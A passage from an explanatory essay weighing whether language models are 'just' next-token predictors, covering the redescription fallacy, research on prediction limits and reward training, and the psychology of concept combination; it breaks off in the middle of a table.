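They compare the "just" view to the *gene's-eye view* in biology, which George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularized in *The Selfish Gene*. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes. They argue that this view has difficulty with genetic elements that spread by copying themselves even when this disrupts the genome they belong to. Understanding these elements requires considering selection for genomes that work as a whole, as well as selection among genes. The view also has difficulty with development, because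 an organism's growth depends on its surroundings and the spatial arrangement of its parts as well as on its genes. The philosopher of biology David Hull therefore distinguished *replicators*, the units that get copied, from *interactors*, such as organisms, whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators spread.

In the analogy, tokens are like genes, while sentences and paragraphs are like organisms. A model assembles a paragraph by predicting tokens, but describing that process leaves out how the paragraph is organised. To write a sensible paragraph, the model must have learned something about that organisation. Grzankowski and colleagues describe what it has learned as a network of associations among tokens, which records grammatical structure and possibly some structure of meaning.

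Grzankowski and colleagues say that biologists generally agree that the gene's-eye view is no longer sufficient, which its defenders would dispute. The larger weakness is that the analogy establishes little about models. Differences in training text alone may explain the baseball and baking models, since a table of counts built from baseball reports would also do better on pitchers than on eggs. A defender of the mechanism claim could also accept a "network of associations among tokens", because that is close to what they already think a model is. Grzankowski and colleagues do show that token prediction is an incomplete explanation. This doesn't settle whether the missing part involves representing what the words are about, and they explicitly leave aside whether models are sensitive to meaning.

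They also draw a formal parallel between learning and evolution. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each successful response gains weight and becomes more likely, much as a successful type of organism becomes a larger share of its population. The parallel fits training on rewards fairly well but pretraining less well, because in pretraining the model can learn without first trying a token and succeeding.

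### The redescription fallacy

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term *redescription fallacy* for the pattern of reasoning that these arguments attack. The fallacy is to conclude that a system cannot model a mental capacity simply because its operations can be described in less abstract, more deflating terms. By the same reasoning, a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain cannot think because it is a collection of firing neurons. Such arguments omit a premise they need, that nothing made of such operations could have the capacity in question. This premise is false for pianos and brains, and anyone who applies it to language models has to provide evidence for it.

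Sometimes there is evidence for a "just" claim. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, whose makers had written a suitable response in advance for anything a person might say to it. It would converse like an intelligent adult, yet most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent, because it only looks up responses that other people thought of. "It just retrieves answers" would be a correct description of Blockhead and a good reason to deny it intelligence, because the thought experiment specifies how the machine works.

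Millière and Buckner treat the idea that a language model is a Blockhead as a null hypothesis, the default that evidence would have to overturn. They have reason to take it seriously, because researchers have shown that deep networks can memorise random labels for millions of items, where there is no rule to learn. They argue that language models do more than memorise, and can blend patterns from their training text into new outputs. The evidence they list as relevant to such disputes includes a model's architecture, learning objective, size, training text, behaviour, and internal representations and computations. The training claim concerns only the learning objective. In their view, even the architecture, objective, size and training text together are often not enough to determine what a trained model can do.

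The charge of fallacy doesn't apply to every critic. It fits the passages from Tyler Austin Harper in the previous section, where he moves directly from the claim that models guess words to the conclusion that they don't think. Bender adds that text contains form without meaning, and Shanahan adds that a model cannot check its words against the world. Their arguments may fail, but both try to supply the missing premise, so they need to be answered on their merits.

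A conclusion can also be true even if a popular argument for it is bad. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) gives doubt that predicting the next word could lead to consciousness as an example of an intuition that does not by itself rule out conscious machines. Klatzmann and Doerig nevertheless report that scientists broadly agree that current AI systems are not conscious, but agree much less about why.

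### Whether the comparison with people holds

Critics reply that the examples of neurons and evolution may not carry over to language models. Describing a person as muscle movements caused by electrical signals is misleading because it leaves out something we know people do, which is weigh reasons and decide. A similar description of a language model, as a system that calculates likely words, may leave out nothing of the kind, and if so, it isn't misleading.

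This reply identifies a real gap in the comparison. We know that low-level descriptions of people leave out their reasons because we know about people in other ways, and we can't assume that there is something similar to add for a model. But the critic has to show that there is nothing to add, not just that there may be nothing. Knowing what engineers intended is also different from knowing what the weights compute, because the engineers chose the architecture and the loss, and training then set the weights. This is a problem for those who say that models differ from human thought because engineers built them to predict words.

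The critic also has to explain how reasons fit into a brain. Some researchers doubt that mechanisms at the level of neurons fully explain this. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* discusses work by Kevin Mitchell and Henry Potter of Trinity College Dublin, who argue that neuroscience needs a broader idea of causes than mechanisms alone provide. Even if they are right about brains, the critic would need a separate argument to show that a trained network's computations have no comparable higher-level causes.

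Antikythera's *Ourselves* lists objections that neuroscientists raise to loose comparisons between brains and neural networks, including that real neurons send spikes rather than continuous values, that they are far more complex than the units in a network, and that the standard training algorithm is biologically implausible. These are good reasons not to infer human psychology from a network, but they don't determine which abilities a network can have, because different machinery can do the same job. Klatzmann and Doerig mention addition, which a calculator can do without the biology a brain relies on.

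### From behaviour to what the network computes

People who reject "just autocomplete" can make a mistake that mirrors the redescription fallacy. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls it the *ascription fallacy*: concluding that when a person and an AI system produce the same output, the ability that explains the person's output must also explain the system's. For example, a calculator and a schoolchild can both answer "56" to seven times eight, but only the child might have got the answer by reciting a times table.

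Behaviour is thus a poor guide to mechanism unless researchers design tests to separate the possibilities. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) gives the example of a model that sorts pictures of cats and dogs from pictures of inanimate objects. The model might have formed a general category of animals, or it might rely on background cues that happened to accompany animals in its training pictures. Varying the pictures can show how reliable and flexible its ability is, and so which account is more plausible. Similarly, to find out whether the model that answers "Austin" relies on word patterns or on an internal state for Texas, researchers need to test it on cases where the two would lead to different answers, or make measurements and changes inside the network.

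## Whether training by prediction limits what a model can learn

The best-known argument that next-token prediction can teach a network more than word patterns comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. He made it in March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the culprit, and the network has to predict the next word. Sutskever argues that the better a network predicts such words, the better it understands the text.

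### What good prediction requires

Sutskever calls text a "projection of the world" because what people write depends on what happens to them and what they want. He argues that a network that captures the patterns in text very well therefore has to represent some of what produced them. One of his examples is a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, which developed a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Another is that models trained only on text can identify red as more similar to orange than to blue.

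AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* adds that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. In an example the post credits to Yudkowsky and Soares, doctors keep notes on patients with a new disease they don't understand. A doctor only has to observe a fever to write that a bat farmer with a cough later developed one, but a reader needs something like a theory of the disease to predict the fever from the earlier notes. A predictor could therefore learn more from the notes than the doctors understood when they wrote them.

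Sutskever suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a good enough model could also get past that limit by working out what an unusually wise and capable person would do, even if no such person exists. This is more speculative than the example of the doctors, because the fever recorded in the notes can correct a bad prediction, while nothing in the training text can correct a bad guess about a person who doesn't exist.

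These arguments describe what a very good predictor would need, but real networks are far from perfect predictors. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and four suspects, each with a one-token name. A network that gives each suspect the same probability has a loss of 1.39 on the culprit's name (the natural logarithm of 4), but this adds only 0.000014 to its average loss over the novel. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to correct this failure, though skill at working out motives may also help it predict many other passages. A network can also beat random guessing without solving the crime, for example by learning that the obvious suspect in a detective story is seldom guilty. Even Sutskever was cautious about the models of 2023. When Huang said that naming the murderer takes a fair amount of reasoning, Sutskever replied that the models' reasoning was not yet at the level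 of their other abilities.

Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, turned the example into a test, using mystery stories from Project Gutenberg. GPT-4-turbo named the culprit correctly in 83.5% of cases, GPT-4o in 82.7% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 74.1%. But the models had probably seen these stories in training, along with summaries that give away the ending, so Gupta also changed the characters' names. Accuracy fell when characters swapped names, as would be expected if the models relied partly on memory. Gupta reports in the abstract that famous names lowered accuracy, but in the results section that accuracy rose when the characters had names from Harry Potter or Hollywood. Gupta also describes the task as naming the culprit after reading the story, and does not report removing the detective's explanation. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the models could solve a mystery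 from its clues.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A cleaner test of shortcuts uses data from a process the researchers fully understand. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting their suns under Newton's laws and wrote the positions as sequences of tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million of these sequences. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

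They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had been using masses and distances to predict orbits, it should have learned the forces easily from a few examples, but its predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fit these predictions, and it found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered Newton's law.

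They found something similar in models trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, with each move as a token. When they trained one model further to write out the board, it often got squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The model had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves, which was all its original training had rewarded.

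These results count against Sutskever's claim that predicting well means understanding the underlying reality. They are weaker evidence against the idea that networks represent something about the world. Kepler predicted the planets' positions from the elliptical shape of their orbits, decades before Newton explained that shape by forces. A network that had learned only Kepler's laws would fail this test, but it would still have learned facts about the planets, which are more than surface patterns.

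*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces part of the failure to the network's design, specifically how it represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into about 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it never fully did. The paper reports that transformers can learn the Newtonian model if researchers build in three general assumptions: that nearby positions are similar, that motion is continuous, and that the next position depends mainly on the recent past. With a short context, the networks learned a model based on forces. With a long one, they learned a model based on the geometry of the orbit, like Kepler's. The task in both cases was to predict the planet's next position, so training on prediction can lead a network to Newton's law but doesn't always do so.

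### What the lowest possible loss guarantees

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, a mathematical paper from December 2025, examines whether a network that is good at predicting one token at a time must also produce good longer passages. It gives a guarantee that holds whatever method the network uses. The paper measures quality with a test, which is a program that reads the text so far and the next *k* tokens and either flags the passage or doesn't. The test's *advantage* is the share of the model's passages it flags minus the share of real passages it flags. If the advantage is zero, the test cannot tell the model's passages from real ones.

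The proof runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose a test flags 30% of the model's ten-token passages and 10% of the real ones, so its advantage is 0.2.
2. Making the flagged passages less probable would improve the model. The proof shows that the right adjustment lowers the average loss by at least the square of the advantage divided by 4*k*, which here is 0.04/40, or 0.001 per token.
3. A slightly larger network could make this adjustment itself, because it only needs room for the test and some working memory.
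4. So if the best network of the next size up has almost the same loss, no such test can exist, since the larger network could have used it to lower the loss further.
5. The loss starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, so only a limited number of increases in size can lower it by that much. If developers pick a size at random from a large enough range, then with a probability of at least 0.9 the next size up brings only a negligible improvement.

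If a small program could check each line of an algebraic derivation, then minimising next-token loss in a large enough network would also make its derivations pass that check about as often as those in the training text. This holds even if nobody knows what the check is. The network size needed grows with the length of the passage being checked and the complexity of the check, but not with the length of the whole document.

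The guarantee covers recurrent networks, which read text in order and keep a running memory, but not transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for a network of a given size, which may never happen in practice. It also averages the loss over the whole distribution of text rather than a finite sample, so it doesn't establish how much text a network would need.

The network may also need an enormous amount of time to run. The paper gives the example of completing "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Checking an answer is easy, but computer scientists believe no efficient method can find the factors of very large numbers. Someone who can write the document in any order could choose the primes first and multiply them, while a model that writes from left to right has to factorise the number. Predicting tokens and generating whole documents can therefore give the same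 probabilities but require different amounts of computation.

The guarantee is weaker than it seems for the detective novel, because the advantage is an average over all positions in a document. If passages are ten tokens long, only ten of the novel's 100,000 starting points give a passage containing the culprit's name. A test that detects only a wrong name therefore has an advantage of at most 0.0001. A model could name the wrong person every time and still satisfy a guarantee that limits the advantage to 0.01.

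### A simple task that the usual training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, look instead at what training produces. They first address a common objection to these models, that small errors build up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has a more than 86% chance of containing an error. They reply that this concerns how people use a trained model, and that a program could check the output and go back after an error. Their own worry is that training may never produce an accurate predictor.

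Their task is to find a path through a diagram in which several separate paths lead out from one starting point. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the start and the goal. For example, if the connections are 7→12, 12→40, 7→31 and 31→5, the start is 7 and the goal is 5, the correct answer is 7, 31, 5. The easy method is to work backwards from the goal, because only 31 leads to 5 and only 7 leads to 31.

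Pretraining and instruction tuning always show the network the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, and in this task those tokens reveal too much of the answer. Given 31, the network can find 5 by looking up the connection that begins with 31, without using the goal. On longer paths, this works for every step except the first one after the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans" cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the network has learned it, only the first step can still train the network to work backwards from the goal. That method is hard to learn from a single token, because an error at one stage usually makes the answer wrong, so a partly correct method barely improves the prediction.

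The researchers trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a network with a different design, on up to 200,000 examples. The networks learned the training examples perfectly. On new diagrams of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, or one time in five when there were five paths. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Training the networks to write the path backwards from the goal improved performance greatly, and even small networks trained from scratch could then solve the task. Training a network to predict all the steps without seeing the earlier ones also worked on some of the easier diagrams, but this was usually too hard to learn.

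This is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which assumes that a network reaches the lowest loss possible for its size. The trained networks were far from the lowest possible loss on new diagrams. A network that guesses among five first steps has a loss of 1.61 at that point, while one that works backwards could have a loss of zero. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that the usual training can miss a good solution, even when changing the order of the answer is enough to make it learnable.

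Their explanation applies to tasks in which a writer has to decide a later part of the text before writing an earlier part. They suggest that a network trained on novels might similarly learn to resolve conflicts without learning to plan them, but they did not test this. In a detective story, the author has to choose the culprit before planting the clues, so a model could learn to name the culprit at the end and still be bad at plotting. They add that a model may learn such tasks by prediction if its training text includes the intermediate steps before the answer, such as the steps back from the goal in the path task.

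### Training for reward instead of a match

The difficulties so far concern training that matches existing text. Post-training on preferences or checkable rewards uses a different objective, which in a common form is to maximise

average reward − β × drift

The reward is the response's score. The drift measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the earlier model's. It is the average, over responses from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. The number β sets how heavily drift counts. Some developers omit the drift penalty when a program can check the answers.

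Suppose a model can respond to "who was the president in 1880" in only two ways. It can continue the sentence as though it came from a history book, or it can answer "Rutherford B. Hayes". In the training text, the continuation appears 90% of the time and the answer 10%. Reproducing these proportions minimizes next-token loss, so the base model answers the question 10% of the time. Now suppose the answer earns a reward of 1, the continuation earns 0, and β is 0.25.

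| Probability of answering | Average reward | Drift | Reward − 0.25 × drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.59 | 0.46 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.42 |

Answering about 86% of the time gives the best result, even though the text contains an answer only 10% of the time. The general solution is to multiply each response's old probability by *e*^(reward/β), then rescale the results to add up to 1.

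Kelsey Piper has this change in mind when she denies, in The Argument, that chat models are simply next-token predictors. She also gave the base version of GPT-2 the question about 1880 with an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter. The model treated the instruction as part of a text and continued with a story about a Mrs. Taylor and her old documents. Piper believes that almost all the intelligent behaviour of current assistants comes from later training. She thinks they are more accurately described as machines that interpret text and find the response their makers would most approve of.

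The reader who replied that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions also claimed that almost all the information in a model is already in the base model. Sutskever's view is closer to the reader's than to Piper's. He told Huang that the second stage of training does not teach new knowledge, and NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes him calling it the stage "where we communicate to the neural network what we want".

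The formula supports part of the reader's case, because reward training multiplies probabilities that the earlier model already assigned. But a softmax gives every token some probability, so one could describe almost any change to a language model, including all of pretraining, as a shift in its distribution. That description doesn't distinguish a model that already answered well half the time from one that would have needed a billion attempts to answer well once. Piper's example has a weakness too, because a base model stronger than GPT-2 can often answer a question when the context cues an answer. Her comparison shows that post-training changes what a model does by default, but not that it adds an ability.

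### Whether rewards add abilities

A practical way to investigate whether reward training adds new abilities is to give the base model many attempts at the same problem. If it solves the problem 2% of the time, it has about a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts. A reward-trained model that solves the same problem 60% of the time is far more useful, but its training may only have made it succeed more often at something the base model could already do.

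In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after training that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually solved more of the problems. The researchers concluded that this training mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and that it can narrow the range of problems they solve. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, however, did extend that range.

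One objection is that many attempts make lucky guesses more likely. Answers in the American AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of being right at least once. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a solution only if another language model judged its reasoning correct too, and found that the reward-trained model kept its lead even with many attempts. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found that base models had produced valid solutions to hard problems. They had also seen the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely works. So luck probably explains only part of their result.

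Another objection is that the training was too short or the problems too familiar. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model on rewards for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. This fits how reward training works. It can reinforce only solutions that appear in the model's own responses, but reinforcing easier ones may lead the model to produce harder ones, which can then be rewarded.

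*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, tests whether rewards can teach a model to combine abilities it already has. The researchers invented functions that change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so the model could not have seen them in pretraining. For instance, if one function adds an "x" to the end of a string and another reverses it, applying both in that order turns "cat" into "xtac". The researchers first taught a model with eight billion weights to apply each function separately, then hid the definitions and rewarded correct answers to problems that applied one function to the result of another.

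After this training, the model did better on new combinations, including ones that nested more functions than any it had practised. Rewarding the model for single functions did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning it on correct worked solutions to the combined problems. The skill also carried over to a number puzzle if the model already had the basic skills for the puzzle. Yuan and colleagues argue that studies like Yue and colleagues' miss such gains when they use problems that the base model can already solve in a reasonable number of attempts.

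The experiment controls what the model knew beforehand much better than a test on contest mathematics can. It is also evidence against the idea that post-training only makes familiar answers more frequent, since the model improved on deeper combinations than those it had been rewarded for. But each function has an exact definition that stays the same when it is combined with another, whereas ordinary concepts can change meaning in combination. For example, a "stone lion" is made of stone but isn't an animal.

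## What concept combination is and what would count as evidence of it

*Concept combination* means forming a new concept from familiar ones, as when someone hears "stone lion" for the first time and pictures a statue. Psychologists, who usually call it conceptual combination, have studied it closely since about 1980 because it is hard to explain with simple theories of what a concept is. Their findings also help to establish what would count as evidence that a language model has the same ability.

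### The pet fish problem

In one influential theory, a concept is a *prototype*, a summary of what typical members of a category are like. Hampton (1996) points out in *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts* that people who describe birds mention feathers and beaks, which all birds have, but also flying and migrating in winter, which many birds don't do. In this theory, the more of these properties a creature has, the better an example of a bird it is.

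Problems arise when two prototypes combine. Typical pets are cats and dogs, and typical fish are cod and trout. A goldfish or guppy has little in common with any of these, yet it matches people's idea of a pet fish very well (Hampton, 2017).

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised this problem in 1981 as an objection to using *fuzzy set theory* to explain how prototypes combine. In this theory, things can belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1, and the usual rule for "A and B" takes the lower of the two degrees. If a guppy scores 0.7 as a pet and 0.3 as a fish, the rule gives it 0.3 as a pet fish, but intuitively it should score higher than 0.7.

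The following year, Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, tested such intuitions on other people. They showed pictures of 48 objects to three groups of 20. One group rated how well each picture illustrated an adjective, such as "brown", another how well it illustrated a noun, such as "apple", and the third how well it illustrated the whole phrase. On a ten-point scale, pictures that fitted the adjective received these average ratings:

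| Kind of phrase | Adjective | Noun | Whole phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like "brown apple" (brown counts against being an apple) | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 |
| Like "red apple" (red counts in favour) | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 |
| Like "unsliced apple" (makes little difference) | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 |

For phrases like "brown apple", the lower of the two single-word ratings is 3.54, the higher is 6.93, and their average is about 5.2. All three are well below the 8.52 that people gave the whole phrase. The experiment could not properly test the rule on pictures that didn't fit the adjective, such as a brown apple shown with "red apple", because most people rated them zero.

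One solution, proposed by Smith, Osherson and two colleagues in 1988, is to build a prototype for the whole phrase first and then compare the object with that. To form "blue apple", a person starts from the apple prototype, replaces its usual colours with blue, and gives colour more weight. This explains why a brown apple is such a good example of a "brown apple". But the method leaves the other properties of apples unchanged, so it doesn't explain how people know that a blue apple would be rare.

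Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red herring and the pet fish*, argued that concepts cannot be prototypes. People can understand an unlimited number of new phrases, and the standard explanation is that concepts are *compositional*, meaning that the parts and their arrangement determine the whole. But the prototypes of "pet" and "fish" do not determine the prototype of "pet fish". Fodor and Lepore therefore considered it about as certain as a finding in cognitive science can be that concepts do not have a statistical structure.

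Hampton and other defenders of prototypes reply by giving up strict compositionality. On their view, the parts of a phrase contribute a good deal to its meaning, and general knowledge supplies the rest. For example, people know that pet fish live in tanks because they have seen some, and they use this knowledge when they interpret the phrase. This seems right about people, who need a reliable way of getting from the parts to the whole, but not one that ignores everything else they know. However, it makes combination harder to detect, because someone who describes a pet fish correctly may have combined two concepts or may just have remembered a goldfish.

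### Properties that carry over, appear or disappear

To measure what happens to properties when concepts combine, Hampton asked people to list properties of two categories and of their overlap, such as "pets which are also birds", and asked other people to rate how important each property was to each of the three. A property is *inherited* if it is true of at least one of the original categories and of the combination, and *emergent* if it is true of the combination but of neither category. It is *cancelled* if it is true of at least one category but not of the combination, as "warm and cuddly" is true of pets but not of pet fish. People generally kept the properties they thought necessary to a category and dropped only some of the merely typical ones.

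Emergent properties were rare. Of 174 properties, only 3 were emergent for both orders of the phrase ("birds which are also pets" and "pets which are also birds"), and 11 were emergent for at least one order. Most of these came from memory. People said that pet birds live in cages, which is not true of pets or birds in general, because they knew about parrots and parakeets. Hampton contrasts such cases with those in which people imagine a scenario. For example, someone who has never heard of a pet skunk can foresee the smell in the house and infer that a vet must have operated on the animal.

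People relied more on scenarios when the parts clashed. In a study of social types such as the Oxford graduate who works in a factory, raters rejected 63 properties for both parts but accepted 22 of them for the combination, including "disaffected". Hampton also asked 20 people to describe impossible objects, such as a piece of furniture that is also a fruit. By his rough count, about 170 of the properties they gave were emergent and about 220 belonged mainly to one of the parts. Some people imagined a fruit that took a very long time to decay, others imagined furniture that needed regular replacement, and others left the fruit growing on its vine in the living room. Two people noticed the fire risk of a lampshade that was also a book, one by predicting that it would catch fire and the other by making it fire-resistant.

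These results matter for designing experiments on models, because even people will produce few emergent properties when they combine ordinary overlapping categories, and stranger pairs may have several good answers.

*Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinctions to language models, using simpler examples. An apple on a toothpick is unstable, although instability is not a typical property of apples or toothpicks, and a rotten apple is no longer crisp. The paper takes its three types of property from *Feature Availability in Conceptual Combination* (Springer and Murphy, 1992), which asked people to verify statements about things such as peeled apples. A peeled apple is round like any other apple, but it is white only because someone has peeled it. If people looked up each word's properties before combining them, "round" should have been easier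 to verify than "white". Instead, "white" was easier, even when the phrases appeared extremely quickly.

Later experiments make this harder to interpret. *Relevance and Feature Accessibility in Combined Concepts* reports that the advantage for emergent properties reversed when people first read a paragraph that made the noun's own properties relevant. Swinney and colleagues (2007), in *Conceptual Combination During Sentence Comprehension*, found that while people listened to a sentence, the noun's properties became active before emergent ones. So how easily people verify a property is a poor guide to when it came to mind. "White" may be easier to verify simply because mentioning peeling draws attention to what is under the skin.

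### Relations, borrowed properties and word order

Many noun pairs name something that doesn't belong to both categories. School furniture, for example, is not a school. The psychologist Edward Wisniewski distinguished interpretations that link two things by a relation, such as furniture *for* schools, from those that transfer a property from one thing to the other, such as "zebra clam" for a clam with stripes. To understand "zebra clam", a listener has to find a property that zebras are known for and clams could have, and then fit it to a shell instead of a hide. *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (Coil and Shwartz, 2023), drawing on earlier psychological work, gives the example of "cactus fish", which people prefer to interpret as a spiky fish rather than a green one because spikes are more characteristic of cacti.

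People often agree on what a new noun pair means. *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds* (Li, Carlson and Potts, 2022) builds on experiments in which Levin and colleagues asked people to interpret pairs such as "stew skillet" and "swamp squash". When the second noun named an artefact, people usually took the first to describe how it is made or used, so a stew skillet is for cooking stew. When the second noun named a natural kind, they usually took the first to give an essential property, such as where a squash grows. In most such pairs, the second noun, called the *head*, determines what kind of thing the whole is, so reversing "duck potato" to get "potato duck" changes the thing named from a potato to a duck.

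### Systematicity and neural networks

Sensitivity to order is part of a more general property called *systematicity*. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought has this property: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by proposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. Both thoughts contain the same symbol for John in different roles, so a mind that can build one has what it needs to build the other.

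Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that neural networks lacked this kind of structure. In a simple network, a single unit might stand for the whole thought that John loves Mary. An engineer could easily build that network without a unit for the thought that Mary loves John. If the network instead used separate units for John, loving and Mary, the same three units would be active for both thoughts, so their activity wouldn't show who loves whom. If engineers added a way to represent these roles, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the network was only a new way of running a system of symbols, like the transistors in a computer.

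Their argument is mainly about explanation. It is compatible with a network learning to behave systematically, but it implies that the fact that it is a network would not explain this behavior. A defender of networks can answer that training explains it, because text is full of sentences in which the same words swap roles, and a network that handles them all in the same way will predict them better. Researchers can test whether a given network has learned to do so.

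Systematicity is also in tension with the research on apples. Systematicity is easiest to explain if each part contributes the same thing to every combination, but "apple" contributes red to some phrases and white to others. A system that combines concepts well has to keep track of each part's role while letting the parts affect each other.

### Why an average is not enough

One simple way to combine two words in a computer is to represent each as a *vector*, a list of numbers, and take the average of the two lists. Suppose, with invented values, that the numbers measure how strongly each word suggests certain properties:

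| Property | "peeled" | "apple" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Has lost its skin | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.45 |
| Pale inside | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Neither word suggests white, so their average doesn't either. Giving one word more weight doesn't help, because a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.1 is still 0.1. An average always lies between the values of the parts, so it also could not produce the 8.52 that Smith and Osherson found for phrases like "brown apple".

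The numbers in real word vectors don't have labels like these. But the same result holds if a program measures "white" by a fixed weighted sum of the numbers, because the score of the average equals the average of the scores. An average also ignores order, so "duck potato" and "potato duck" get the same vector.

A context-sensitive combination could instead let one word's properties change the effect of the other's. For example, it could use these two rules:

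white = apple's own whiteness + (has lost its skin × pale inside) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91

red = apple's own redness × (1 − has lost its skin) = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

The first rule produces the emergent property and the second cancels the red. Neither is a stored fact about peeled apples, and both apply to other things. A carrot isn't pale inside, so under the first rule, peeling it doesn't make it whiter.

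The average keeps some of the information needed to infer "white", since "has lost its skin" and "pale inside" both have a value of 0.45. A later step could still arrive at "white" by multiplying them. So finding something like an average at one point in a network doesn't show that the network never combines the concepts. A transformer can combine them because attention can bring information about "peeled" to the position of "apple", and the layer's next calculations can respond to two things occurring together in a way that no average does.

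### Five tests of combination

A convincing demonstration that a model combines concepts should meet five conditions:

1. The combination is absent from the training text, or very rare in it.
2. The answer includes a property that neither part suggests alone, or drops one that a part does suggest.
3. Swapping or replacing the parts changes the answer correctly.
4. An internal representation of the combination causes the answer.
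5. The model can use the new concept in further inferences.

Rarity is difficult to establish because companies seldom release their training text. Song and colleagues used the Google Books collection as a substitute and compared how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log<sub>2</sub> [P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word))]

Their phrases averaged −1.03, which corresponds to the words occurring together about half as often as chance would predict. Two-word concepts from an existing database averaged 5.78, which corresponds to about 55 times as often as chance. The calculation leaves out phrases that never occur in the books. More importantly, a rare phrase may describe a common fact. A model that has never seen "peeled apple" may still have read that apples are white under the skin.

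Li and colleagues use nonsense words to avoid the problem of rarity. In their prompts, they define one string of letters as, say, a tropical yellow fruit and another as a piece of furniture, then ask what the two mean together. The model cannot have read about that compound, but it must learn the two definitions before it can combine them. GPT-3 did much worse with nonsense words than with real ones.

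To test the second condition, researchers need to ask the same model about each part separately, as Hampton did with people. "Delicious" would not count as an emergent property of an apple on a toothpick, because apples are delicious on their own.

A good swap test includes cases where the answer should stay the same. "Fish which are also pets" and "pets which are also fish" refer to the same animals, so a model that changes its answer completely is reacting to word order alone. Swapping the words in "duck potato," however, should change the answer from a plant to a bird.

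Evidence that an internal state causes a model's answer has to come from inside the network. For example, researchers could record the network's internal state for "peeled carrot" and use it to replace the state for "peeled apple". If the model then gives the apple's color as orange, the state helped to produce the answer. Showing that a program can read "white" from the state for "peeled apple" is weaker evidence, because the network may not use that information.

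Someone who imagines furniture made of rotting fruit should also infer that it would attract flies and come with a short guarantee. Song and colleagues mention a scientific example, the "light wave". Nobody could observe light waves, but light shares properties such as reflection with other waves, and this led to a theory of light. Because one person may imagine a book-lampshade that burns and another may imagine one that doesn't, an experimenter should check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other rather than compare them all with a single answer key.

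### Three rival explanations

A model might give a good answer about a new phrase without combining the concepts in it. It might recall a description of the phrase from its training text. It might draw an analogy with a similar phrase, as in Coil and Shwartz's example of treating a "chocolate crocodile" as a "chocolate bunny". Or it might list words that often appear near "chocolate" or "crocodile", such as "sweet" and "teeth".

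| Condition | Recall | Analogy to a near neighbour | Loose association | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
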